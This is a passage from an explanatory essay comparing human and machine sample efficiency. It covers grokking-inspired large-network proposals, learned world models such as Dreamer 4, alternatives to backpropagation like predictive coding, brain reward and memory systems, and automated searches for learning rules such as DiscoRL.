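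The idea builds on a phenomenon called grokking. When researchers train a small network on an arithmetic task, it may soon get every practice problem right but nearly every new one wrong, because it has memorised the answers. If they keep training it for long enough, it sometimes begins to solve the new problems too. The usual explanation is that memorising requires large parameters, which weight decay keeps shrinking. A general rule works with smaller ones, so once the network finds such a rule, it tends to keep it.

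Gwern suspects that today's language models stop at the memorising stage, settling on the nearest set of parameters that predicts the text well, a mixture of remembered passages and shortcuts. A much larger network would have more routes away from that solution, and repeatedly raising the learning rate would "catapult" the network out of it. Such a network would seem to be failing for most of its training and would remember little of what it had read, but it might eventually learn rules that work on unfamiliar problems. Gwern thinks this would also explain why people forget their early childhood and why children's abilities often arrive in spurts.

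The full experiment would train a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and perhaps more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million carefully chosen words. Gwern also suggests smaller trials. Researchers could select the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems and check whether a catapulted network improves on them at a faster rate than an ordinary one, with a different exponent. Average scores would hide the effect, since memorising works well on common problems. They could also test whether a small image classifier trained this way resists images subtly altered to fool it.

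Gwern reports that there is essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on repeatedly raising the learning rate in large ones. The arithmetic would be affordable. One pass through 100 million words (about 130 million tokens) with 100 trillion parameters takes

6 × 10¹⁴ × 1.3 × 10⁸ ≈ 8 × 10²² operations

so a thousand passes would take about a sixth of the computation that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Memory is a bigger obstacle, because storing one byte per parameter would fill 1,250 H100s, and training needs several times that. Gwern adds that researchers lost interest in very large networks after the Chinchilla results, and that anyone who tried this would probably give up when the early results looked bad.

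Mandal's team tested one ingredient of Gwern's proposal, repeated rises in the learning rate, and the results are not encouraging. After many cycles, a network drifted away from good solutions and its later copies were individually worse, so the gain came from combining copies, not from one network suddenly finding better rules. But those networks had 18 parameters per token, while Gwern's would have hundreds of thousands. The team also looked mainly at average loss, which Gwern considers the wrong measure. The proposal remains untested, and Gwern rates it "unlikely".

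### Practising inside a learned model

Computation can also replace experience when a system has to act. In model-based learning, an agent first learns to predict what will happen after each action, then uses those predictions to plan or practise. A robot that has dropped a few cups could, in principle, rehearse picking one up thousands of times without breaking another.

EfficientZero V2, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2024, learned Atari video games this way. For each decision, it samples a few actions, predicts where each would lead, and uses most of its computation on the promising ones. It also reviews recordings of its earlier play, using its improved predictions to work out which actions would have been better.

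The researchers allowed EfficientZero V2 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human reference score, its median across 26 games was 1.29, so it comfortably beat the human score in at least half of them. A few very high scores raised its mean to 2.43.

People still beat every algorithm in the researchers' comparison on 9 of the 26 games. Such agents do worst in long games with rare rewards, which require a lot of exploration. Practising in imagination doesn't help much there, because an agent can't rehearse opening a treasure chest if it has never seen one. People start with the kind of knowledge about objects that Dubey's team hid from its players.

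Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in 2025, went further by learning *Minecraft* without playing the real game. It trained on 2,500 hours of recorded play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions, and learned to simulate the game. It then practised inside its own simulation. It became the first agent to collect diamonds in the real game after learning only from recordings. Collecting them takes thousands of actions in the right order. Earlier systems that imitated recorded players did much worse with 100 times as much data.

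In another test, the researchers gave it all 2,500 hours of video, but included the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 of those hours. It still learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions. This matters because there is a lot of video in the world, but very little of it comes with a record of what each person's muscles were doing.

Neither result shows that AI can learn as efficiently as people in general. The recordings alone would take a person about five months of waking hours to watch, and they show people who already knew how to play. Both systems also learned one game at a time, with fixed rules and a small range of events. Nobody has built a learned model of the whole range of situations a language model deals with.

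Companies have had little reason to try learned models in mathematics and programming, where they do most of their reinforcement learning. A computer can run a program and check the result, which often takes less computation than predicting it and is always more accurate. Learned models should help most where real attempts are slow, expensive or dangerous.

Driving is such a case, and Waymo and Tesla already train their software inside learned simulations, so a lack of imagined practice can't explain why the software needs so much more data than a teenager. The size of the computer in the car might explain some of the difference. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If driving follows a law like Chinchilla's, a model of fixed size can't get below a loss of E + A/N^α, however many miles it learns from. A bigger computer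 might then improve the car's driving more than another billion miles of data would.

### Does imagined practice count as experience?

Byrnes objects that these methods make machines look more efficient than they are. He says it would be interesting if somebody showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 of its 40 million games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, but the 40 million would still be an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He makes the same point about training on the same text four times. He accepts that such techniques are valuable to an engineer with plenty of computing power and little data, but thinks they are irrelevant to comparing machines with people.

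One reader replied that the brain might do the same thing unconsciously, running simulations many times faster than real events. Brains do replay recent experience, notably in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but Byrnes found the suggestion implausible.

The arithmetic supports Byrnes, at least for chess. Imagining 40 million games at one a minute would take 76 years without a break. Fitting them into ten years of study at eight hours a day would require imagining about 23 a minute, and the exchange contains no evidence that brains do this. A grandmaster must therefore learn more from each game, real or imagined, than AlphaZero did.

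The same reader's stronger suggestion was that people imagine in larger steps. Someone planning a journey thinks "take the train to the airport" and skips the thousands of movements involved. A few imagined steps can then cover several hours, and a few imagined journeys can be enough to choose between plans. Dreamer and EfficientZero mostly predict one small action after another, so they need far more simulation to look as far ahead. Language models can probably plan in large steps to some extent, because they learned from text in which people describe their plans that way. But few systems combine planning in large steps with practice inside a learned model.

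If that suggestion is right, people do use imagined practice to save data, but in a form that current algorithms lack. Imagined practice would then be a reason to expect that better learning algorithms exist, not a way to explain the gap without them.

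## What might brains do that current algorithms do not?

Inherited knowledge, larger networks and extra computation explain some of the gap in learning efficiency between people and machines, but probably not all of it. The rest may come from something brains do while they learn. Researchers have proposed a better rule for adjusting connections, richer reward signals, memory that can store new things without overwriting old ones, planning at several time scales, and feedback between brain areas. Each of these could help explain the gap only if brains use it, current AI lacks it, and it reduces the amount of data a learner needs.

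### Why backpropagation looks hard for neurons

Suppose a signal passes through two connections in a row, with strengths w and v, so that the output is v × w × input. If the output is wrong, backpropagation's correction to the earlier connection is

change in w = learning rate × error × v × input

The correction is difficult for a brain to compute because it depends on v, which belongs to a different connection further along. A computer can look up v, but according to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, a synapse changes only in response to signals at its own location, such as the activity of the neurons it joins. In a deep network, the correction depends on every connection downstream.

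A second set of connections could carry the errors backwards, but in standard backpropagation these would need the same strengths as the forward connections. Neurons in the cortex connect in both directions more often than chance would predict, but not always. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) lists further problems. Neurons communicate in all-or-nothing spikes, which lack the smooth slope that backpropagation's calculus requires. The network also has to store every layer's activity until the error signal returns.

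The brain might still do something close to backpropagation. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) shows that useful teaching signals can cross several layers even when errors are sent back through connections with random strengths. The forward connections gradually adapt until the random feedback adjusts them in roughly the right direction. The feedback connections therefore don't have to match the forward ones exactly, at least for simple tasks.

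### Settling before learning

Predictive coding is the best-known alternative. In this theory, each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the next, and the network changes its activity before it changes its connections. *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a bear that expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river. One day it smells salmon but hears nothing, because it has injured its ear.

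A very small network can represent this. The sight of the river activates one middle neuron, which drives a sound neuron and a smell neuron. All three connections have strength 1, so the network predicts 1 for both sound and smell. The correct values, based on what the bear experienced, are 0 for sound and 1 for smell. The learning rate is 0.1.

Backpropagation weakens the connections that led to the wrong prediction. The connections from sight to the middle neuron and from the middle neuron to sound both fall to 0.9. The smell prediction also depends on the middle neuron, so that prediction falls too, although it was correct.

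Predictive coding first holds the sound and smell neurons at what the bear experienced. The middle neuron, with activity h, then settles where the total mismatch is smallest:

mismatch = ½(h − 1)² + ½(0 − h)² + ½(1 − h)²

The minimum is at h = 2/3. Each connection now changes by the learning rate times the activity at its start times the remaining mismatch at its end, and the activity and mismatch are both available locally. The connection from sight drops to 0.967 and the connection to sound drops to 0.956, but the connection to smell rises to 1.022, which compensates for the weaker middle neuron.

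| | Sound | Smell |
|---|---|---|
| What the bear experienced | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction before learning | 1 | 1 |
| After one backpropagation step | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| After one predictive coding step | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Backpropagation corrects more of the mistake in one step, but it makes the smell prediction worse by about half as much as it improves the sound prediction. With predictive coding, the damage is about a sixth of the improvement. Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz (2026), in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding*, proved that the right learning rate for each layer can eliminate this side effect when a simple linear network learns a single example.

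Less interference can mean faster learning. When Song and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method, predictive coding reduced errors faster in a 15-layer image classifier. It also did better with few examples, with one example at a time, and on a series of different tasks, all of which animals face. Oliviers and colleagues found similar benefits on small collections of images.

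These experiments bear directly on sample efficiency, but they used small networks. Developers usually average backpropagation's corrections over a batch of examples, which helps to stabilise its learning. Predictive coding's advantage is also largest in deep, narrow networks, and the brain may not be deep and narrow. In *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026) found that predictive coding, with suitable scaling, makes nearly the same corrections as backpropagation in networks much wider than they are deep. The researchers describe the brain as such a network. If that description is right, predictive coding may be how the brain carries out backpropagation rather than an improvement on it.

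### None of the alternatives wins at scale

Equilibrium propagation also lets the network settle on an answer before it learns. A small nudge then moves the output towards the correct answer, and the network settles again. Each connection changes according to the difference between its local activity in the two settled states. When the nudge is very small, the result matches backpropagation's correction. Target propagation sends desired activity backwards instead of errors. Extra connections estimate what each layer's activity should have been, and the layer moves towards that target.

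ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, is a standard test of whether such methods work beyond small problems. Al Mubasher and Awad collected results for several of them:

| Method | Source of the learning signal | Result on ImageNet | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Errors sent through random connections | About a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy | – |
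| Target propagation | Estimated targets for each layer | Far below backpropagation | – |
| Forward-Forward | A separate score for each layer | 26.2% correct | 76.2% correct |
| Weight Mirror | Errors sent through connections that learn to match the forward ones | 23.4% wrong | 22.9% wrong |

The methods that come closest to backpropagation's performance are the ones that most resemble it. Predictive coding joined them in June 2026, when Kerjan, Høier and Scellier trained a ten-layer network on full-size ImageNet photographs (*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*). The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.2% for backpropagation. Depth is also less of an obstacle than it was. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (*μPC*, 2025) trained predictive coding networks with up to 128 layers, though only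 on simple classification tasks. Generating images is harder, and *PotentialEP* (2026) extends the use of equilibrium propagation for this task from handwritten digits to small colour photographs.

*SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided language models of up to 2 billion parameters into modules that learn without receiving errors from one another. Each module predicts the next token itself, using a copy of the network's final output layer. After 15 billion tokens, the largest two-module network had a perplexity of 21.57, compared with 20.93 for backpropagation. The method saves memory and can speed up training across several chips, but it doesn't save data. Each module uses backpropagation internally, so the method isn't a biological learning rule.

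These results offer little support for the idea that a biological learning rule would close the data gap, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. AI chips suit the large, regular multiplications that backpropagation needs, and engineers have spent decades refining networks to work with it. A rule that relies on constant small local changes runs badly on the same chips. Most of these experiments also compare final accuracy after plenty of training, whereas the claim about brains is that they learn from very little data.

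### Looking for backpropagation in the brain

In *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (May 2026), Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues compared backpropagation's error signals with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. Eight people had each viewed 10,000 scenes in a scanner that shows where brain activity occurs, and another four had viewed 22,500 images while sensors recorded the timing of their brain activity. The researchers gave the same kinds of images to DINOv3, an artificial vision network, and calculated each layer's ordinary response and the error signal that backpropagation would send to it. They then tested how well the responses and the error signals each predicted the brain recordings.

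If the brain uses backpropagation, its error signals should appear after its ordinary responses and move from higher visual areas to lower ones. An artificial neural network's error signals predicted brain activity, including some that the network's ordinary responses did not. But the error signals for every layer matched the brain best at the same moment, which was no later than the best match for the last layer's ordinary responses. The network's ordinary responses matched brain areas in the expected order, with early layers corresponding to early visual areas, but the order tended to reverse for error signals. Both patterns were weak, with correlations of 0.35 for ordinary responses and −0.27 for error signals.

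The result is evidence against the brain running textbook backpropagation, but it doesn't rule out related methods. The recordings can't show individual synapses or separate the layers of the cortex. The volunteers were looking at pictures, not practising a skill, so there may have been little learning to detect. Error signals also depend on a network's training goal, and the brain may have a different one. Raugel and colleagues reduced this last concern by finding similar patterns across eight vision networks with several training goals.

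Other experiments compare only ordinary responses in brains and AI, and similar responses are weak evidence that both learn in the same way. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares brain scans with four networks, each trained by a different rule, and an untrained one. When the networks viewed high-resolution images, the untrained one matched early visual areas better than the one trained by backpropagation. In an area that responds to objects, three of the trained networks matched better than the untrained one, but the results did not distinguish the trained networks from one another.

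Recordings from inside neurons add support for the idea that neurons receive individual error signals. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* reports that neurons received different teaching signals on their outer branches, depending on each neuron's role in the task. A single reward signal broadcast to the whole brain could not produce these differences. Backpropagation and predictive coding both need such individual signals, so they don't favor either theory. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* shows in simulation how special error neurons could carry them. The model learns much as backpropagation does when these neurons influence the network weakly, and learns from targets when they influence it strongly. The brain could lie anywhere between these extremes.

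### Could backpropagation be the better rule?

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation in the 1980s, wondering whether GPT-4 has "actually got a much better learning algorithm than us". In a 2023 interview, he reasoned that such models have about a hundredth as many connections as the brain but know hundreds of times more than any one person.

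That comparison measures knowledge per connection, whereas sample efficiency measures learning per experience. A person has an enormous number of connections and few experiences, while a language model has far fewer connections and far more data. Backpropagation could be excellent at storing a lot of knowledge in a small network and still be poor at learning from a single conversation. Hinton's suggestion is therefore compatible with the data gap, but it weakens the assumption that the brain's way of learning must be better in general.

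Gwern's essay gives several reasons to doubt that biology has a special learning rule. Researchers have proposed biologically plausible rules since 1949, and at best these have performed about as well as backpropagation. Human brains look like scaled-up primate brains, with no obvious new invention. Quite different artificial networks also improve at similar rates as they grow, whereas we might expect a fundamentally flawed design to stall.

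The long run of failures is Gwern's best evidence, though it covers only the learning rules people have thought of. The similarity between human and primate brains is weaker evidence, because a better rule could be hundreds of millions of years old and shared by all primates. Smooth progress also isn't necessarily fast, since a poor learner can improve steadily even if it needs a thousand times as much data for each improvement.

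### What the brain rewards

A learning system needs a rule for correcting its mistakes and a goal that defines what counts as a mistake. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind neuroscience researcher who now runs Convergent Research, told Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* that AI researchers have neglected the choice of goals. They usually give a system one simple goal, such as predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many goals for different parts of the brain, which switch on at different ages. A small genome could hold all of these goals and their timing, because each goal might need only a short rule.

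In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Marblestone draws on Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and hippocampus, starts with little useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, uses rules mostly fixed by evolution to produce reflexes and training signals such as rewards.

The steering part has its own crude sensory processing. The superior colliculus, an ancient visual centre, can detect faces and sudden movement before the cortex has learned what they are. But no innate circuit can recognise a "colleague" or the sentence "there's a spider on your back". Byrnes proposes that the learning part contains many predictors, called Thought Assessors, that each learn to anticipate one innate reaction.

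Marblestone's example is the reflex that makes people flinch when something small and dark darts towards them. Suppose a predictor receives as input which ideas are active just before each flinch. It uses the same update rule as the car-journey program, with a learning rate of 0.5, and all its parameters start at 0.

| Situation | Predicted flinch | Actual flinch | Parameters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
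| A spider in the kitchen runs at the person | 0 | 1 | spider 0.5, kitchen 0.5 |
| The kitchen, with no spider | 0.5 | 0 | spider 0.5, kitchen 0.25 |
| A spider in the shed runs at the person | 0.5 | 1 | spider 0.75, kitchen 0.25, shed 0.25 |
| A friend in an office mentions a spider on the person's back | 0.75 | – | – |

The predictor has learned that spiders predict a flinch better than kitchens do. It now predicts a flinch in the office, even though the innate detector has not detected a spider there. If the steering part responds to that prediction, a sentence can trigger an innate fear and teach the person to avoid whatever led to it. Evolution needs to supply only the reflex and the predictor, because the person learns the concept from experience. Byrnes thinks the brain may have hundreds or thousands of such predictors, including some that connect shame or laughter to complicated social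 situations.

Several findings are consistent with this theory. A large share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where most of the specialised machinery should be if the theory is right. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send training signals to different parts of a learning centre. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a note matches the song of an older bird. This corrective signal weakens when the bird sings to a potential mate and should be performing rather than practising.

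This is good evidence that brains have many specialised training signals, but much weaker evidence for Thought Assessors. The variety of cell types may also partly reflect other jobs, such as controlling hunger and body temperature. Marblestone acknowledges that the theory isn't fully worked out and thinks testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects.

The best evidence from AI concerns curiosity. In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. It earned extra reward for reaching situations new in the current game or rare in its whole history, and it learned how much to explore. This helped in games with rare rewards, but it didn't make the program learn like a person. The slowest game took nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of play at normal speed. DeepMind later reduced the experience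 needed about 200-fold.

Gwern doubts that curiosity explains the data gap, because children don't seem to choose their experiences especially well. They may watch the same video hundreds of times, and they often explore a new game almost at random. Innate rewards could still help, for example by directing a baby's attention to faces and voices, but they explain less about skills as recent as algebra, for which evolution could hardly have built a reward. Rewards influence which experiences a learner has, but they can't by themselves explain why it learns more from each one.

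Marblestone also suggests that the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, such as sounds from sights or a reflex from a thought. Nobody knows whether it does, but learning this way could help a learner get more from each experience than next-token prediction does. The BabyLM models that filled in blanks did learn grammar from less text than GPT-2.

### Learning without forgetting

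Most AI models stop learning when their developers finish training them. Training a model on something new afterward often makes it lose old skills, because the corrections change parameters that those skills also use. The bear's weakened expectation of salmon is a small example. People forget things too, but learning to cook doesn't make them worse at driving.

Neuroscientists think the brain avoids this problem by having a fast memory and a slow one. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hippocampus can record an event after one or a few exposures. It activates only a small group of neurons for each event, so similar memories overlap little. During sleep, it replays recent events to the cortex, which changes slowly and learns what many events have in common. This transfer, called consolidation, lets the brain remember a single event without overwriting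 what it already knows.

The brain also controls when its connections can change. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) describes a cortical circuit in which some inhibitory cells normally suppress activity in a neuron's outer branches. When something important happens, other cells silence these inhibitory cells, and the neuron's connections can then change. Most artificial networks lack such a control and apply the same update rule to every example.

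Replay has already helped AI. DeepMind's 2013 Atari player stored its experiences and trained on random samples from them, an idea partly inspired by the hippocampus. Developers can also reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into new training. Gwern argues that ordinary training on such a mixture is enough and AI has no obvious need for anything like sleep. But this method requires storing the old data and paying to process it again, which makes it hard for millions of separate assistants to learn continuously from their own users.

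Companies mostly work around the problem with longer context windows and searches of stored documents, but neither changes a model's long-term knowledge. Google's 2025 Nested Learning project is closer to the brain's solution. It divides a network into parts that update at different rates, so fast parts can adapt to recent information while slow parts preserve older knowledge. The project's test model, Hope, predicted text somewhat better than standard networks of similar size and handled long documents better. The models were small, and the tests didn't show that an AI assistant could learn a job over several months. In October 2026, Zador and colleagues still listed AI with memories at several time scales as a goal for the next five years.

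Continual learning could therefore explain why a model gains so little from working alongside people. It is a poor explanation for why early training takes trillions of tokens, because developers mix subjects together at that stage and have less reason to worry about forgetting. Models are also very good at storing text. Gwern points out that they can memorise whole pages after one reading, which few people can do without special techniques.

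### Planning at several time scales, and feedback

The brain also divides control of the body between fast and slow systems. When a person's head moves, a reflex turns the eyes the other way within about 10 milliseconds to keep the view steady. New glasses make this reflex inaccurate, so the cerebellum gradually adjusts it over hours or days. The conscious parts of the brain can plan a walk across the room without having to learn how to keep the view steady.

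Dividing a task this way could save data, much as planning a journey in large steps reduces the amount of simulation needed. The neuroscientific evidence is strongest for movement and much weaker for abstract thought. Zador and colleagues report that most robots use either a reliable hierarchy that engineers wrote by hand or one flexible system that learns everything. Combining the two remains an open problem, so it is too early to say how much data this would save.

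In the cortex, feedback connections from higher areas to lower ones are at least as numerous as the connections going up, so the brain can use an early guess to look again at an ambiguous image. Most artificial networks pass information through many layers just once. Language models get some of the same benefit as feedback by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back. Feedback could let a smaller network do more, but there is little evidence that it would let a network learn from less data.

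### Which candidates have the best evidence?

The strongest candidate is fast and slow memory. Neuroscientists have studied replay in detail, AI has already benefited from a simple version of it, and deployed models clearly cannot keep learning. The second strongest is specialised rewards. Brains certainly have them, and curiosity has helped AI explore, but nobody has shown that a richer set of rewards greatly reduces the data a general learner needs.

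A better learning rule ranks third. It is the only candidate here that has needed less data than backpropagation in direct comparisons, but this advantage has appeared only in small networks. Planning at several time scales ranks fourth because it has had few convincing tests outside movement control, and feedback ranks last.

Both leading candidates could be added to a system that still uses backpropagation. The brain's advantage may therefore come mostly from factors other than its rule for changing connections, including what it remembers, when it learns and what it finds rewarding.

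## Can automatic search find better learning algorithms than people do?

Evolution changed the brain's memory, rewards and learning rule together, and kept the combinations that left more offspring. AI researchers usually work on one of these at a time. If that difference explains why brains learn more from less data, researchers might do better to build programs that search for learning algorithms than to design the algorithms by hand. This approach is called meta-learning. One such search has already beaten the best hand-written rules at video games, though it needed far more play than a person does.

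### Clune's case for automatic design

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) calls the usual way of doing AI research the "manual AI approach", in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and somebody eventually has to put them together. Clune lists dozens of possible blocks, such as attention mechanisms and remedies for forgetting, and asks how long it would take to find the right version of each. Combining them could be even harder, because a block may work well with some blocks and badly with others, and a machine with dozens of interacting parts would be very difficult to debug.

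Clune's alternative, the AI-generating algorithm, would have to automate three things:

- the architecture, meaning how a network's parts are laid out and connected
- the learning algorithm
- the environments in which the system learns.

Clune considers the environments the hardest, and researchers had studied them least.

Clune expects automatic search to find better learning algorithms than people do, partly because of the history of computer vision. In the field's early decades, people tried to program the whole system. Later they designed detectors for edges and textures by hand, and a learning algorithm worked out how to use them. From about 2012, networks that learned everything from the images themselves did better. By 2019, automatic searches had also found network layouts that beat the best hand-designed ones on ImageNet.

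Clune also points out that this approach has worked once, when evolution, a very simple process, produced the human mind. But evolution needed "unfathomable amounts of computation", and nobody knows how to get the same result with much less. Clune thought automatic design was somewhat more likely than manual design to reach general AI first, but he was very uncertain and recommended pursuing both.

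Learned detectors did replace hand-designed ones, but people wrote backpropagation, the algorithm that learned them. People also invented the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. So the trend Clune describes is strong for what a system knows but much weaker for how it learns. This makes the history weaker evidence for automatic search of learning algorithms than it looks.

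### Adjusting the rule that does the adjusting

The car-journey program shows how a machine can improve a learning rule. Its rule included a learning rate of 0.02, which a person had chosen. For the journey of 4 kilometres and 2 traffic lights, the first estimate was 5 minutes short. After one correction, the remaining error is

5 − 5 × rate × (4² + 2²) = 5 − 100 × rate

At a rate of 0.02, that leaves an error of 3 minutes. At 0.03 it would leave only 2, so an automatic process would raise the rate, and keep raising it until it reached 0.05, where one correction removes the whole error. There are now two loops, an inner one that changes the parameters and an outer one that changes the rule for changing them.

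However, 0.05 is right only for that journey. Suppose the next one is 6 kilometres with 2 lights, and the estimate is again 5 minutes short. The correction is now 5 × 0.05 × (6² + 2²) = 10 minutes, so the new estimate is 5 minutes too long and the error is as large as before. The old rate of 0.02 would have left an error of only 1 minute. A search that tests rules on too few tasks can easily find one that fails on others.

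### How DiscoRL finds a rule

Meta-learning researchers want to search over much more than one number. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) described a learning rule found by training agents in toy environments, which also worked to some extent on Atari games. But *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, a 2022 paper, reported that searches with little human-designed structure had still not succeeded.

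Oh et al. (2025), at Google DeepMind, then ran a much larger search, published in *Nature*. In their method, DiscoRL, the update rule is itself a neural network, which they call the meta-network.

1. Many agents each play in their own environment. At every step, an agent's network outputs a policy, which gives the probability of each possible action, and several predictions. A few predictions have a fixed meaning, such as how much reward an action will bring. The others start with no meaning at all.
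2. The meta-network receives a short stretch of each agent's play, including its outputs, its rewards and whether the game ended. It works backwards through the stretch and produces targets, which are the values the policy and predictions should have had.
3. Each agent adjusts its parameters to bring its outputs closer to those targets. The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first the agents learn nothing useful.
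4. After a series of these adjustments, the system calculates how small changes to the meta-network would have affected the rewards the agents earned. It then changes the meta-network in the direction that would have earned more.
5. After many rounds, the researchers stop changing the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

The fourth step applies the earlier learning-rate calculation to every parameter of the meta-network. It uses backpropagation, but sends the error signal back through the agents' learning as well as their networks.

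The search also gave meaning to the predictions that started with none. According to a reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, they often jump just before a large reward, and they carry information about how uncertain the agent's policy will soon be. The usual algorithms don't use these signals. Later predictions also affect the targets for earlier ones, so the search rediscovered bootstrapping, a technique people had already invented for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns one guess from a later, better-informed guess.

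### How good is the discovered rule?

Oh and colleagues first ran the search on 57 Atari games and called the learning rule it found Disco57. Its interquartile mean was 13.86 on the human-reference scale used for EfficientZero V2. This measure averages only the middle half of the results, so that a few extreme games can't dominate. On average, those results were nearly 14 times as far above random play as the human reference. No published hand-designed rule had scored as high.

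But the researchers had searched for the rule on the same games, so its results on other games are better evidence. Disco57 beat published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with automatically generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. It would also have placed third in a 2021 contest at NetHack, a very complicated dungeon game, without any of the game-specific help that designers often build in.

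A second search added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks to the Atari games. The resulting rule, Disco103, did about as well as the first search's rule on Atari and better on every other benchmark in the main comparison. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to the best known result on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Searching on a wider variety of tasks evidently helps produce a better rule.

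The search for Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's TPUv3 chips. Each core is slower than an H100, but even at H100 speed the search would have used about 2.4 × 10²³ operations, less than a two-thousandth of the estimate for training Grok 4. Few university groups could pay for this, but the leading AI companies could afford searches hundreds of times larger.

However, a high score doesn't mean that the rule learns from little experience. The summary implies that a full experiment on one game takes about 200 million steps. Even if each step is a single frame of 60-frame-per-second video, that is more than 900 hours of play. EfficientZero V2, which people designed, beat the human score in at least half of its games with two hours of play per game. DiscoRL shows that an automatic search can write a better update rule than people have, but not that the search can close the data gap.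 A more direct test would be to choose rules by how well agents play after two hours, then check those rules on games the search hadn't used.

People also designed much of DiscoRL. They chose the agents' architecture, the predictions with fixed meanings, the use of targets, the method for improving the meta-network, and the environments, most of which were games that other people had made. DiscoRL automates part of one of the three things Clune wanted to automate. Nearly all the evidence comes from games with a short list of possible actions, so it isn't clear that the method would work for a robot with dozens of joints.

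### Other ways to search

DiscoRL's rule is hard to read because it consists of a network's parameters. Other methods search for rules written as equations or code. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on the same problems. Black-box learning trains a network to act as the rule, as DiscoRL does. Distillation trains a second network to imitate the first. Symbolic distillation looks for a formula that imitates the first network. The last method asks a language model to propose new rules as code, tests them, and gives the model the scores so it can try again.

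| Method | Experience needed | Can people read the rule? | Copes with complicated rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | A lot | Hardly | Best |
| Distillation into a network of the same size | No more than black-box learning | Hardly | Well |
| Symbolic distillation | No more than black-box learning | Partly | Badly |
| Language-model proposals | Little | Yes | Moderately |

Most of the language model's guesses are sensible, so it needed only tens of trials. An earlier search, which used random changes to find an optimiser called Lion (an optimiser turns error signals into parameter changes), tested 30,000 candidates in a single run. But the language model's proposals stayed close to its starting point. When Goldie's team gave it a standard optimiser, Adam, its best proposal was nearly the same as Adam and appeared early in the search. Staying close to a known method can also help.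 In another test, the language model's rules did worst on the tasks used for the search and best on new ones, because they resembled a standard method that already worked on a wide range of tasks.

The search failed badly on an optimiser with many unusual inputs, such as how inactive each neuron had become. Many of its proposals wouldn't run. The researchers couldn't use it at all for one type of rule, because there was no suitable algorithm to start from. Needing a starting algorithm is a serious limitation if the goal is to find a new principle of learning. However, they used o3-mini, a weak model by the standards of late 2026, and ran each search only once because of the cost.

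In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus write complete update rules, and prohibited several standard techniques, including bootstrapping, to push these newer models away from familiar ideas. In each round, the language model either rewrote one component of a rule or combined two rules. New rules that scored at least as well as the average of the current population replaced the worst ones. Over ten rounds, the best score rose to between 0.65 and 0.69 out of 1 with GPT-5.2, but only to between 0.37 and 0.47 with Claude.

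Sygkounas and colleagues then tuned the best two rules from GPT-5.2 and compared them with four standard algorithms on ten simple control tasks, five of which had not been used in the search. At least one of the discovered rules had the top score on three tasks, every method got full marks on two, and neither discovered rule was the best on the other five. On a task in which a two-legged figure learns to walk, the better discovered rule scored 1,604, while the best standard algorithm scored 4,595. The discovered rules were also unstable, and their performance often fell after peaking.

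Both rules first learn to predict the environment and then plan a few steps ahead, so both use model-based learning. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules recombine existing mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new kind of update. People had also fixed the network's size, its optimiser and the rest of the training procedure.

### Is this evolution or engineering?

Byrnes predicted some of these limits when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, he compares the human genome to the code engineers write for an AI system, and a person's lifetime to the system's training. Engineers do the work of evolution in this comparison, so it has no separate evolutionary process. Similarly, people who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and tried things out, rather than running thousands of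 generations of random changes to wings.

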